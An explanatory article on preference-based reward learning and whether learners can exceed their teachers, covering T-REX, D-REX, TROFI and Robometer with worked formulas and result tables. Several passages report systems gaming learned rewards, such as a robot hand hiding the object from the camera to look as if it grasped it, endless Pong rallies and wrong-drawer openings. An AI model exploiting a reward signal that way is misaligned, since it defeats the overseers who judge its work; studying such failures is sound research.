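# Self-training in preference-based reward learning and how far a learner can exceed its teachers

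## What it means for a learner to exceed its teacher

Preference-based reward learning methods train a machine on tasks whose goals are hard to write as a formula. A person or another program compares pairs of attempts and marks the better one in each. A model learns from these marks to score any attempt, and further training pushes the machine towards behaviour that scores highly. Much of the early work used simulated robots and video games. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's fame to the release of ChatGPT, and developers of language models now use it routinely.

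Systems trained by preference-based reward learning sometimes become better at a task than their teachers. A teacher here is anything that supplies the learning signal, from a person whose driving the system copies to a program that grades its essays. How far a system can exceed its teacher has become a practical question because models now often produce the training comparisons themselves. The answer depends on which of the teacher's abilities the system has to exceed.

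### A clumsy driver

A clumsy driver in a racing simulator takes an *action*, such as steering or braking, at each moment. The car's *state* at that moment includes its position, its speed and its distance to the nearest barrier. The recorded sequence of states and actions from one attempt is a *trajectory*. The rule that picks an action in each state is a *policy*. A policy can be partly random, so in the same bend the driver may brake in time nine times out of ten and too late once.

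Suppose every ten metres of track adds one point and each collision subtracts fifty. This scoring rule is the *true reward*, and the total over a trajectory is its *return*. A two-minute run of 4,000 metres with three collisions has a return of 400 − 150 = 250 points. A slower run of 3,600 metres with one collision has a return of 360 − 50 = 310. Many formulations also make later rewards count less by multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps into the run by γ^*t*, for some number γ below 1.

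The learner is given recordings, and perhaps a remark from the driver that the second run went better, but never the scoring rule. From these it can fit a *learned reward*, a model's estimate of the true reward. A driver with poor reflexes may still be able to tell which runs are good, and preference-based methods exploit this difference between driving skill and judgment.

### Why copying stops near the demonstrator's level

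The simplest way to use the recordings is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to make the driver's recorded action in each state as probable as possible. The network also learns to brake late, as the driver did. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, note that a clone usually performs only as well as the demonstrator's average, or slightly better if the demonstrator's mistakes are random. In their tests on Atari games, the demonstrations averaged 1,524 points on Beam Rider and the clone scored 1,269; on Enduro the figures were 85.5 and 83.4. On Q\*bert the clone beat the demonstrations, 1,014 to 770, but that was the best of three training runs and the scores varied widely.

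*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof that explains this pattern. It considers a model that learns from several experts who all face the same situations equally often. If the model fits the data perfectly, its probability for each action is the average of the experts' probabilities. Expected reward is linear in those probabilities, so the model's expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards and cannot exceed that of the best expert.

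A learner can avoid the limit in the proof by not sampling from the distribution as it stands. Suppose an expert picks the best of five actions 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. A faithful copy is also right 60 per cent of the time, but a copy that always takes its most probable action is right every time. Lowering a model's sampling temperature moves it towards this second behaviour, and with many experts the effect resembles a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on games by players rated no higher than 1000 or 1300, and at a temperature near zero both models played at about 1500. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Their explanation is that its data were less diverse.

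Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this effect skill denoising and add two others. In skill selection, experts write more often about what they know, so more of the pooled data on each topic comes from the right source. In skill generalisation, the model combines facts that no single expert knew together. Their denoising experiment used a graph of facts about fictional entities. Each of 100 simulated experts knew a fifth of the facts and made independent errors on the rest, and a small language model trained on their writing answered over 80 per cent of the queries correctly. All three effects need experts who differ. A clone trained on a single driver who always brakes late cannot average the habit away.

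### Why inferring the goal does not, by itself, lift the cap

An obvious remedy is to infer what the driver was trying to do and then do it better. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this by estimating a reward from demonstrations and then training a policy to maximise it. However, classical versions look for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is close to optimal. If the driver brakes late, they favour a reward that makes late braking correct, and a policy that optimises this reward also brakes late. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, describe this as looking for a reward that justifies the demonstrations, whereas their own method, T-REX, looks for one that explains a ranking of them. They also point out that a reward of zero everywhere satisfies the classical criterion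 perfectly, because it makes any behaviour optimal, yet carries no information.

The cap is easy to see in an influential algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng from 2004. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as speed or contact with another car, with unknown weights *w*. Let μ(π) be the expected discounted total of each feature under policy π. The value of the policy is then

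$$V(\pi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

The algorithm finds a policy whose feature totals are within a small distance ε of the expert's, so the policy's value is within ε of the expert's value, above or below, whatever the weights are. Syed and Schapire (2008), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, observed that such a learner does almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly".

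Their own algorithm was an early exception. It requires the designer to state in advance whether each feature is good or bad, so that every weight is zero or positive. The learner then plays a game against an imaginary opponent who picks the weights that make the learner look worst in comparison with the expert:

$$v^* = \max_{\psi} \min_{w} \left[ w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E \right].$$

Here ψ is the learner's policy and μ_E is the expert's feature totals. The value v\* is never negative, and it is positive if some policy collects more of every good feature than the expert does. The learner then outperforms the expert by at least v\*, up to a small error, under any weights consistent with the signs the designer chose.

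Syed and Schapire tested this in a simulated car on a three-lane highway. One of their experts drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road. Both this expert and the policy from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm had 2.23 collisions per second. Syed and Schapire's policy drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. When they ran their algorithm with no expert at all, the result was the same on these measures. With a teacher that bad, the improvement evidently came entirely from the designer's knowledge of the features' signs. A designer unsure of a sign can enter the feature twice, once negated, but doing so for every feature forces v\* to zero, and the learner goes back to imitating the expert.

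### Four standards for "better than the teacher"

Claims that a learner has surpassed its teacher can refer to any of four standards, and passing one often says little about the next.

The lowest standard is the average demonstration. The driver's two runs returned 250 and 310 points, so a policy with an expected return of 290 beats the average of 280. It does not beat the best demonstration, which is the second standard. When there is only one demonstration, these first two standards coincide. Brown, Goo and Niekum define the two separately, and their results on Beam Rider illustrate the difference. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which rewards a policy for behaviour that a second network cannot tell apart from the demonstrator's, scored 1,778 there, above the demonstrations' average of 1,524 but well below the best of them at 2,216. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the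 same method scored 2,700 against a best demonstration of 1,168, so the imitation cap is a strong tendency in practice but does not hold for every imitation algorithm.

A third standard is the ranker's own skill at the task. The ranker need not be the demonstrator, and there may be no demonstrator. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for tasks that people can recognise but not perform. They taught the Hopper robot to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, collected in under an hour. Few people could operate the robot's joints well enough to demonstrate a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed upright. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports "sometimes superhuman" performance from this method, meaning that the system sometimes performs the tasks better than humans do. This does not show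 that the system judges performance better than its rankers do.

The fourth standard, the ranker's ability to judge, is much harder to exceed. OpenAI concedes that the algorithm is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about which behaviour looks correct. In one trial, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. The developers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped the evaluators judge depth.

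A learner can pass the fourth standard in a limited sense. If a ranker sometimes presses the wrong button, a model fitted to hundreds of comparisons can be more consistent than any one of them because random errors tend to cancel, just as a majority vote can beat a single chess player. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, so a thousand more comparisons from the same badly placed camera would have reinforced the trick the robot learned.

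### From comparisons to a score

Turning "this run was better" into a number requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Nearly all the methods that follow use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two items have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a ranker prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

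If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that A is preferred is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. If A's score rises to 4, the probability becomes 0.95. Scores of 102 and 101 give 0.73 again, because only the difference counts. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who wins.

Training uses the formula to infer scores from the ranker's choices. It starts with arbitrary scores and adjusts them to reduce a penalty of −ln P for each choice, where P is the probability the formula gives that choice. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the ranker preferred A and 1.31 if the ranker preferred B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. A trajectory's score is the sum of the learned rewards along it.

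Christiano and colleagues built this into a loop of three processes that run at the same time. A policy learns by trial and error to maximise the current learned reward. The system picks pairs of one- to two-second clips from the policy's recent behaviour and shows them to a person. It also refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, assuming that one human answer in ten is random to allow for mistakes. With 700 human comparisons per task, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The system never got past the first level of Q\*bert, but on the driving game Enduro it beat a standard algorithm that had access to the game's score, because the human rankers gave credit for progress towards overtaking a car, which the game's score did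 not count.

### Where the extra performance comes from

A learner can exceed its teacher for three reasons. First, comparisons carry information about bad behaviour as well as good, and they let a person indicate how to improve on every demonstration. Second, the learner can practise in its environment. According to OpenAI, the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice while a person spent less than an hour judging backflips, and in that time it could discover movements that nobody had shown it. Third, the learner can search. The system tries many policies, or a language model writes many answers, and training keeps those that score highest.

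Demonstrations, comparisons, practice and search all fail to supply the true reward. Brown, Goo and Niekum cite the result that observed behaviour alone cannot identify it, whether or not the demonstrator is optimal. Comparisons narrow the possibilities, but they constrain the learned reward only on the kinds of behaviour people have compared. Practice shows the learner what its actions lead to, but not whether those outcomes are good. Search finds whatever the learned reward scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. For example, when Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the learned reward for Pong sometimes penalised losing a point without rewarding winning one, and the policy settled into extremely long rallies in which neither side scored.

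### The same ideas in language models

For a language model, the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action. The standard method trains a reward model on pairs of responses, then optimises the language model against that reward model, with a penalty if the language model moves too far from its starting point.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, usually known as DPO, that needs no separate reward model. It scores a response by taking the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before training, then multiplying by a constant β. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the scores of the preferred and rejected responses into a predicted probability that the first is preferred. If β is 0.1, and the model has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other, the score gap is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14,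 and the predicted probability is 53 per cent. Training widens the gap. Lambert stresses that DPO still learns a reward, which is implicit in the model's probabilities. He also gives a common explanation for why DPO's best results may fall short of those from methods that use fresh samples. DPO's pairs usually come from earlier versions of the model or from other models, so the model gets no feedback on its current responses.

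The ranker can also be a program. A *judge* is a language model that receives instructions, a prompt and two responses, and returns a verdict. Developers first used judges as a cheap way to evaluate chatbots, and soon used them to create training data. Lambert reports that judges tend to do worse on reward-model benchmarks than models trained specifically to score responses. When a developer stores a judge's verdict and trains on it as if a person had given it, the verdict is a *pseudo-label*.

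*Self-training* means training a model on labels that it, or an earlier version of it, produced. The process usually starts from some human-labelled examples, called the *seed data*. In self-rewarding language models, for example, a single model writes the responses and also judges them, so the fourth standard applies to the model itself. The model can become a better writer than it was, as long as it can distinguish its better answers from its worse ones, but a fault it fails to detect in its own answers will enter the next round of training data with a favourable label.

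## Learning a reward from ranked trajectories

In Christiano and colleagues' method, a person must keep comparing clips while the policy learns. T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation) needs a ranking only at the start. Brown and colleagues rank a few recorded attempts at a task from worst to best, fit a reward to that ranking, and train a policy on the reward with no further human input. The attempts can all be poor, as long as some are worse than others. The recordings only have to show what happened, so a video of a game is enough, even without a log of the player's button presses.

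### From a ranking to a reward

Most of the demonstrators in the T-REX experiments were programs. For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues trained a policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, saved copies of it at regular intervals, and had the copies play full games. They used twelve of these playthroughs, which varied in quality, as demonstrations and ranked them by true score.

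Twelve recordings form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, and 66 labels are very few for training a network that takes images as input. To get more labels, T-REX compares segments of the recordings. It picks two recordings at random, takes a segment of the same length from each, and labels the segment from the higher-ranked recording as the better one. On most of the Atari games, this produced 6,000 pairs of segments, with each segment 50 to 100 observations long.

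A neural network then learns to assign a reward r̂(s) to every state s. For Atari, a state is a stack of four consecutive frames, so that the network can detect motion. The loss for one pair of segments is the Bradley-Terry penalty, with the summed rewards R as the scores:

$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{R_{\text{better}}}}{e^{R_{\text{better}}} + e^{R_{\text{worse}}}}, \qquad R = \sum_{s} \hat{r}(s).$$

The clumsy driver's one-collision run is ranked above its three-collision run. If T-REX cuts 50 states from each, and the untrained network's outputs average 0.08 on the better run's segment and 0.11 on the worse run's, the sums are 4.0 and 5.5. The formula gives the correct order a probability P of 1 / (1 + e^1.5), or 0.18, so the loss is 1.70. Training reduces the loss by raising the outputs on the better segment and lowering those on the worse one, with a strength proportional to 1 − P, which is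 0.82 here. If the averages later reach 0.12 and 0.09, the sums are 6.0 and 4.5, P is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. The adjustments are then weaker because 1 − P has dropped to 0.18.

The label does not indicate which of the 50 states made the run better. That information emerges only over many pairs. If the reward were a table with a separate entry for each state, one pair would change a state's entry in proportion to

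$$(1 - P)\,(n_{\text{better}} - n_{\text{worse}}),$$

where the two counts are how often the state occurs in each segment. Empty straight road occurs about equally often in both, so its reward hardly moves. A car scraping along a barrier occurs more often in the worse runs, so its reward falls. A neural network also carries each change over to states that look similar, which is how it can score play better than any it has seen.

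Finally, PPO trains a policy using r̂(s) as the reward at each time step instead of the game's points. On Atari, this took 50 million frames.

### Choices in the training pairs

Each segment inherits its label from the whole recording, and a good run contains bad moments, so some labels are wrong. Shorter segments give more distinct examples but make wrong labels more common. Brown and colleagues used 50-step segments for simulated robots, whose recordings lasted 1,000 steps. On the racing game Enduro, policies trained with rewards learned from short segments scored no points. For that game, they trained the reward on 2,000 pairs of nearly complete recordings, keeping only every third to sixth frame.

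On the other Atari games, the segment from the better recording must not start earlier than the segment from the worse one. Without this rule, the end of a bad game of Breakout, with many bricks gone, could be paired with the start of a good game, with the wall intact, and the intact wall would be labelled as better. The rule improved results, but it also biases the reward towards rising as a game goes on, an assumption about the task that does not come from the ranking. This assumption suits games in which progress accumulates, but it suits a task such as a robot holding a tray still less well.

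For the simulated robots, T-REX trains five networks on different random pairs, divides each network's output by its standard deviation to put all five on the same scale, and uses the average. A single network may rely on an accidental feature of a few segments, but the other four often won't, so averaging reduces that feature's effect. However, all five learn from the same recordings, so averaging can't remove an error that the recordings cause.

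Atari games also show the score on the screen, so a network could fit the ranking by reading the score, or just by counting its digits, without learning anything about how to play. Brown and colleagues blacked out the score and the number of lives in every game, along with other indicators such as the oxygen meter in Seaquest and half the dashboard in Enduro.

### Eight Atari games

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. The last two columns of the table come from a separate test in which crowd workers ranked the same recordings.

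| Game | Best demonstration | Average demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of crowd labels | T-REX, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 686 | 3,336 | 63.0% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 14.5 | 221 | 88.1% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 39.8 | 587 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 6,742 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −15.6 | −2 | 79.6% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 627 | 32,346 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
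| Seaquest | 600 | 373 | 747 | 80.4% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 333 | 1,033 | 84.7% | 1,005 |

A version of behavioural cloning that uses only video scored below the average demonstration in every game, so imitating the recordings does not explain T-REX's gain. Each T-REX score is the average over 30 episodes for the best of three training runs with different random seeds. A single run will usually score lower, but the table does not show by how much.

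The gains also depend on how weak the demonstrators were. Brown and colleagues compare T-REX with a 2018 method by Ibarz and colleagues that combines demonstrations with 3,400 preference labels. On Beam Rider, that method scored 4,100, far below the 19,844 of its best demonstration. T-REX scored only 3,336, but its best demonstration was so poor that this was more than double the demonstration's score.

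Better evidence for the learned reward comes from testing it on play outside its training data. Brown and colleagues compared predicted and true returns on recordings that included much stronger play than the demonstrations. The two rose together in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In Space Invaders, the frame with the highest predicted reward shows every alien destroyed, which no demonstration had achieved. The prediction for that frame depended mainly on the state of the protective barriers and almost not at all on the position of the player's ship.

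### Pong, Hero and Q\*bert

In the other three games, the predicted returns matched the true returns less well, yet the scores ranged from zero to forty times that of the best demonstration.

In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear win or loss. The demonstrators lost by 6 points at best, and those who lost more slowly played for longer, so the better demonstrations were also longer. The resulting policy lost by 2 points on average. This beats the best demonstration, but an agent that had learned the aim of Pong would win. Christiano and colleagues had a similar problem earlier, when their Pong policy learned to rally endlessly.

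Hero is a maze game in which the player blows up walls, rescues people and destroys enemies. The T-REX policy scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. Brown and colleagues attribute this to poor extrapolation and the game's complexity. A ranking of whole games gives little information about which of these objectives made one demonstration rank above another.

The most striking result in the table came from Q\*bert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid while a snake called Coily gives chase. The policy learned to lure Coily over the edge repeatedly for points, which none of the demonstrations had shown. The learned reward predicted true returns poorly, so the policy's success is little evidence that the network had worked out the goal. Crowd labels that were only 76 per cent accurate led to a score twice as high, which is also hard to explain by a better reward. Without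 the game's score to check against, a developer could not have distinguished this exploit, which happened to raise the score, from one that did not.

### Human players and human rankers

Brown and colleagues tested whether T-REX needs demonstrations from a program by training it on 12 recordings of novice human players in each of five games, again ranked by true score. The policy far outscored the best human recording in Q\*bert (6,869 to 875), Space Invaders (1,092 to 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 to 4,210). It did worse than the best recording in Ms Pacman (551 to 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 to 2,600). Both of these games combine mazes with several objectives, as Hero does.

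A developer who had the true score could train on it directly instead of using it to rank demonstrations, so the crowd test used human judgments. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read a short description of each game's goal, watched two recordings side by side and chose the better one. Six workers judged each pair, and the majority choice became the label. After Brown and colleagues dropped ties and pairs on which most workers were unsure, between 54 and 59 of the 66 pairs remained for each game. The main text gives the accuracy of these labels as 63 to 88 per cent, although the appendix lists 58.6 per cent for Enduro. Policies trained on the crowd's labels beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Enduro, where the labels were little better than chance, the policy scored almost nothing.

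In a more controlled test, Brown and colleagues started with a correct ranking of recordings of the one-legged Hopper robot and repeatedly swapped neighbours in it. Performance held up until about 15 per cent of the pairs were in the wrong order. This is not a general threshold, because the crowd misordered a larger share of pairs on Beam Rider, Q\*bert and Seaquest, and T-REX still beat the demonstrators there. The kind of error probably matters too, since confusing two nearly equal games should do less harm than confusing a good one with a bad one.

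### Simulated robots and rankings by date

In the locomotion tests, three simulated robots had to move forward as far as possible. When T-REX learned from the worst nine recordings of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, its policy travelled 46.9 units, compared with 12.5 for the best of those recordings. On Hopper, with the best set of demonstrations, it travelled 15.8 units, compared with 8.0 for the best demonstration and 15.9 for PPO trained on the true reward. T-REX failed on Ant, a four-legged robot. With the better of Ant's two sets of demonstrations, its policy travelled only 7.3 units, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration.

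In these tests, Brown and colleagues supplemented the learned reward with a hand-written penalty for large forces at the joints, a common component of robot rewards. The penalty alone produced no forward movement, so the ranking contributed the direction of travel, but the policies were efficient partly because of the hand-written penalty.

The HalfCheetah policies also show what kind of improvement a ranking supports. In the worst recordings the robot crawls, and the policy that T-REX trained on them also crawls, but faster. The order of the recordings indicated that speed is good, but nothing in them showed that the robot could run upright.

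T-REX can also do without a ranker if the recordings come from a learner that is improving. Brown and colleagues sorted the same locomotion recordings by when PPO had produced them, assuming that later attempts were better. The HalfCheetah policies did about as well as with the true ranking, covering 154.7 units, compared with 143.4 for the best demonstrations. Hopper's results were more mixed, though still above the demonstrations. The order was informative because PPO had been improving on the true reward all along, which may not be true of a human beginner's practice. Brown, Goo and Niekum later created rankings by adding increasing amounts of noise to a cloned policy, which does not require an improving learner.

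### Scoring a fixed set of recordings

T-REX needs an environment to train its policy in. A games studio may have a large store of recorded play but no convenient way to run millions of new games. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) uses a T-REX reward to score every state in such a store, then trains a policy by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored data alone. The algorithm trains the policy to choose actions with a high predicted return but penalises any departure from the recorded actions.

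TROFI's scores on twelve datasets of simulated locomotion added up to 1,017, with scores normalised so that an expert gets about 100 on each. The same algorithm with the true reward totalled 992, and behavioural cloning totalled 583. Ranking 5 per cent of the recordings was usually enough, which meant ranking ten for one Hopper dataset. As in T-REX, the rankings came from the true returns. When Sestini and colleagues randomly moved a fifth of the ranked recordings to other positions in the ranking, the score on one HalfCheetah dataset fell only from 92.5 to 90.0.

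Sestini and colleagues attribute the learned reward's advantage over the true reward to the next stage of training, in which a second network estimates future returns. In the cases where TROFI came out ahead, that network predicted returns more accurately under the learned reward. Simply rescaling the true reward on a HalfCheetah dataset also improved the policy. The learned reward was therefore easier to train on, but that does not make it a better account of the goal. Two other details reduce the apparent gain. The headline results use whichever number of ranked recordings worked best on each dataset, and random rewards scored 49 on the Hopper dataset where TROFI scored 80 and the true reward 59.

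On a set of tasks with a simulated robot hand, cloning scored 707 points in total and TROFI scored 128. Training with the true reward scored only 124, so TROFI's low score comes from the offline algorithm rather than the ranking.

### One reward model for many robots

T-REX fits a new reward for every task. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single reward model on about a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, together with videos of people. Given a video and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the table", the model estimates how far the task has progressed at each frame. The open-source robotics library LeRobot includes Robometer, according to Hugging Face's *ROBOMETER* page.

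Liang and colleagues build pairs of videos whose order follows from how they were made, so nobody ranks them by hand. Some pairs contain a success and a failure at the same task, and the success ranks higher. Others contain videos of two different tasks, and the one that matches the instruction ranks higher. A third kind pairs a successful video with a copy in which part of the video plays backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work, and the original ranks higher. Every video in a comparison has eight frames, so the model cannot use length as a clue to quality.

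The training loss adds a comparison term and a progress term, plus a smaller task of predicting whether the robot has succeeded yet:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}.$$

For a successful video of *T* frames, the progress target at frame *t* is *t*/*T*, so the sixth of eight frames has a target of 0.75. Most failed attempts have no such target because nobody has recorded how far they got before going wrong. The comparison term lets the model learn from these attempts too.

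T-REX and Robometer both learn from comparisons, but the comparisons affect the reward less directly in Robometer. In T-REX, the compared scores are sums of the rewards, so each comparison directly changes the reward. Robometer has one output that picks the better video and another that estimates progress, and the policy trains on the progress estimate. The comparisons affect that estimate only through the parts of the network that both outputs share.

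Adding comparisons to the training data seems to help a reward model rank attempts. Liang and colleagues tested how well the model's final progress scores ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts in scenes it had not seen. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for a random one. A model trained only on progress targets scored 0.31. Adding comparisons without any failed attempts raised this to 0.54, and including failed attempts raised it to 0.64. Leaving out the pairs made from rewound videos reduced performance more than leaving out any other kind of pair.

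### What Robometer's policies surpass

Liang and colleagues then used Robometer to improve π0, a robot policy that had learned from human demonstrations. In a cluttered scene, π0 moved a bowl from a dish rack to the table in 20 per cent of trials. After about 40 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, it succeeded in 85 per cent. With rewards from RoboReward, a rival reward model, it reached 55 per cent. On a two-stage task, practice with Robometer raised the success rate from 20 to 70 per cent, while practice with RoboReward left it at 20. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object or dropped the corn beside the pot. Each success rate is based on 20 trials.

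The policies therefore beat the policy they started from and those trained on another reward model. We don't know whether they beat the demonstrators, because Liang and colleagues did not measure how often human operators succeed at the same tasks or compare the policies with them on speed or smoothness. Their progress targets would be poorly suited to such a comparison because they treat the demonstrator's pace as correct, so even a two-second hesitation counts as progress.

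Robometer's gain over using no learned reward was smaller in independent tests. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a sparse reward, which depends only on whether the task is complete. On 40 simulated tasks, average success was 48 per cent with Robometer and 44 per cent without it. Robometer helped in two of the four groups of tasks and hurt in the other two, although its training data had included demonstrations from all four. The gains were larger on real robots, where success rose from 23 to 38 per cent on three precise insertion tasks and from 67 to 82 per cent on three simpler tasks.

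Nie and colleagues also tested the central idea behind Robometer, using the same underlying network on four simulated tasks. Average success over the course of training was 19.6 per cent with progress targets alone and 19.4 per cent once they added comparisons between whole trajectories. It rose to 36.7 per cent when they instead added comparisons within a trajectory, such as the fact that a robot has made less progress just after it drops a cup than just before. Comparing whole attempts doesn't show when things went wrong, because a failed attempt may get most of the way and a successful one may include a drop and a recovery. A policy rewarded for each change in progress needs that information. Liang and colleagues had found that comparisons speed up policy learning, but on only two tasks, so the later result deserves more weight, even though it comes from the developers of a competing model.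 The later result also suggests that ranking finished attempts more accurately does not necessarily produce a better reward for training.

Training can raise a robot's success rate while also making one kind of failure more common. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of failures in which the robot opened a different drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. The pattern held on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 24 per cent of trials with Robometer and to 10 per cent with the simulator's signal.

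Training can make the robot open the wrong drawer more often because that outcome competes with other failures as well as with success. If training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the ideal result multiplies each outcome's initial probability by e^(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. At the start, the robot opened the right drawer in about 17 per cent of attempts, opened the wrong one in 14 per cent, and failed in some other way in 69 per cent. Suppose that opening either drawer scores 0.6, other failures score 0.2, and β is 0.4. The new rates are 30, 25 and 45 per cent. The robot now opens each drawer more often and fails in other ways less often, as it would even if the right drawer scored a little higher.

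Robometer looked accurate on this task because most failures were fumbles, which it easily separated from successes. It barely separated successes from wrong-drawer failures. This is called reward misidentification, in which a learned reward passes a test on held-out data but still leads to bad behaviour when used for training. Luo and colleagues fixed this by redrawing the images that Robometer scored so that every object not named in the instruction stayed in its original position. Opening the wrong drawer then no longer looked like progress. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points. Wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error.

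## Producing the rankings without a human

T-REX needs either a person to rank the recordings or recordings made by a learner as it improved. D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) needs neither. Brown, Goo and Niekum train a copy of the demonstrator, make the copy act more and more randomly, and assume that the more random runs are worse. They rank the runs by randomness, with the least random first, and the rest of the method is the same as T-REX.

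### The procedure

D-REX starts with unranked demonstrations, and a single one can be enough. It trains a clone on them by behavioural cloning, then runs the clone with added noise. At each step, the clone acts as usual with probability 1 − ε and takes a uniformly random action with probability ε. Raising ε from 0 to 1 therefore moves the behaviour from the clone's own to random play.

Suppose D-REX has cloned the clumsy driver. At ε = 0.25, a quarter of the steering and braking commands are random, so the car hits the barrier more often than it would under the clone alone. At ε = 0.75, it makes little progress along the track. D-REX ranks every run at 0.25 above every run at 0.75, regardless of what happened in them, and does not rank runs at the same noise level against each other.

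For each Atari game, Brown, Goo and Niekum generated 20 runs at each of five noise levels. Pairing runs from different levels gives 4,000 pairs, compared with T-REX's 66. They cut 40,000 pairs of segments from these runs, then fitted a reward and trained a policy as in T-REX.

As in T-REX, features that are more common in the worse runs receive less reward. Here the worse runs are the noisier ones, so the fitted reward reflects how each feature's frequency changes with noise.

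### Two assumptions and how to check them

D-REX assumes that the clone is clearly better than random play, since otherwise noise cannot make it much worse. It also assumes that each increase in noise lowers the expected return.

Brown, Goo and Niekum support the second assumption by counting mistakes. Suppose the clone picks the best action with probability β in every state, and there are so many actions that a random one is almost never the best. The probability of a mistake at each step is then

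$$p = 1 - \beta(1 - \varepsilon).$$

If β is 0.7, the clone makes mistakes 30 per cent of the time without noise, 65 per cent of the time at ε = 0.5, and all the time at ε = 1. In a long run the number of mistakes will be close to its expected value, so runs at different noise levels rarely end up in the wrong order. However, this argument counts mistakes without considering how serious they are, and a random twitch of the steering wheel matters much more in a bend than on an empty straight.

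To check both assumptions, Brown, Goo and Niekum plotted the clone's true return against the noise level and found that, on average, it fell almost steadily from about the demonstrator's level to that of random play. A developer without the true reward can't make this plot, but one person can watch the clone next to a random policy to see whether the clone is obviously better. The same person can then judge a few dozen pairs of runs from neighbouring noise levels, without knowing which run had more noise. If the person often prefers the noisier run, the labels are unreliable. As a rough guide, T-REX tolerated about 15 per cent of wrongly ordered pairs on Hopper. The developer can drop comparisons between levels that look alike. For the simulated robots, Brown, Goo and Niekum discarded every pair whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3.

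Breakout, one of the games in their Atari experiments, is an exception to the second assumption. The player has to release a new ball after missing one, and a clone that never does so waits forever. A few random actions can release the ball, so a little noise improves the clone. Brown, Goo and Niekum therefore set the lowest noise level at 0.02 instead of zero.

They also added four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them below all the others. Without these, the learned reward function often gave a small reward for staying alive, and some policies stayed at the start screen to accumulate it. Brown, Goo and Niekum acknowledge that this adds some domain knowledge, and that doing nothing may be the best choice in very risky situations. D-REX needed no human rankings of individual runs, but its designers still judged what counts as bad play.

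### Results on nine tasks

Brown, Goo and Niekum used partly trained PPO policies as demonstrators. They chose policies that scored well above random play and well below what PPO could reach, so the tasks suited the first assumption and left room for improvement. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. Its scores are averages over 20 episodes for the best of three training runs. The last column comes from a control experiment in which PPO received one point for every time step.

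| Task | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 | not run |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 973 | not run |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

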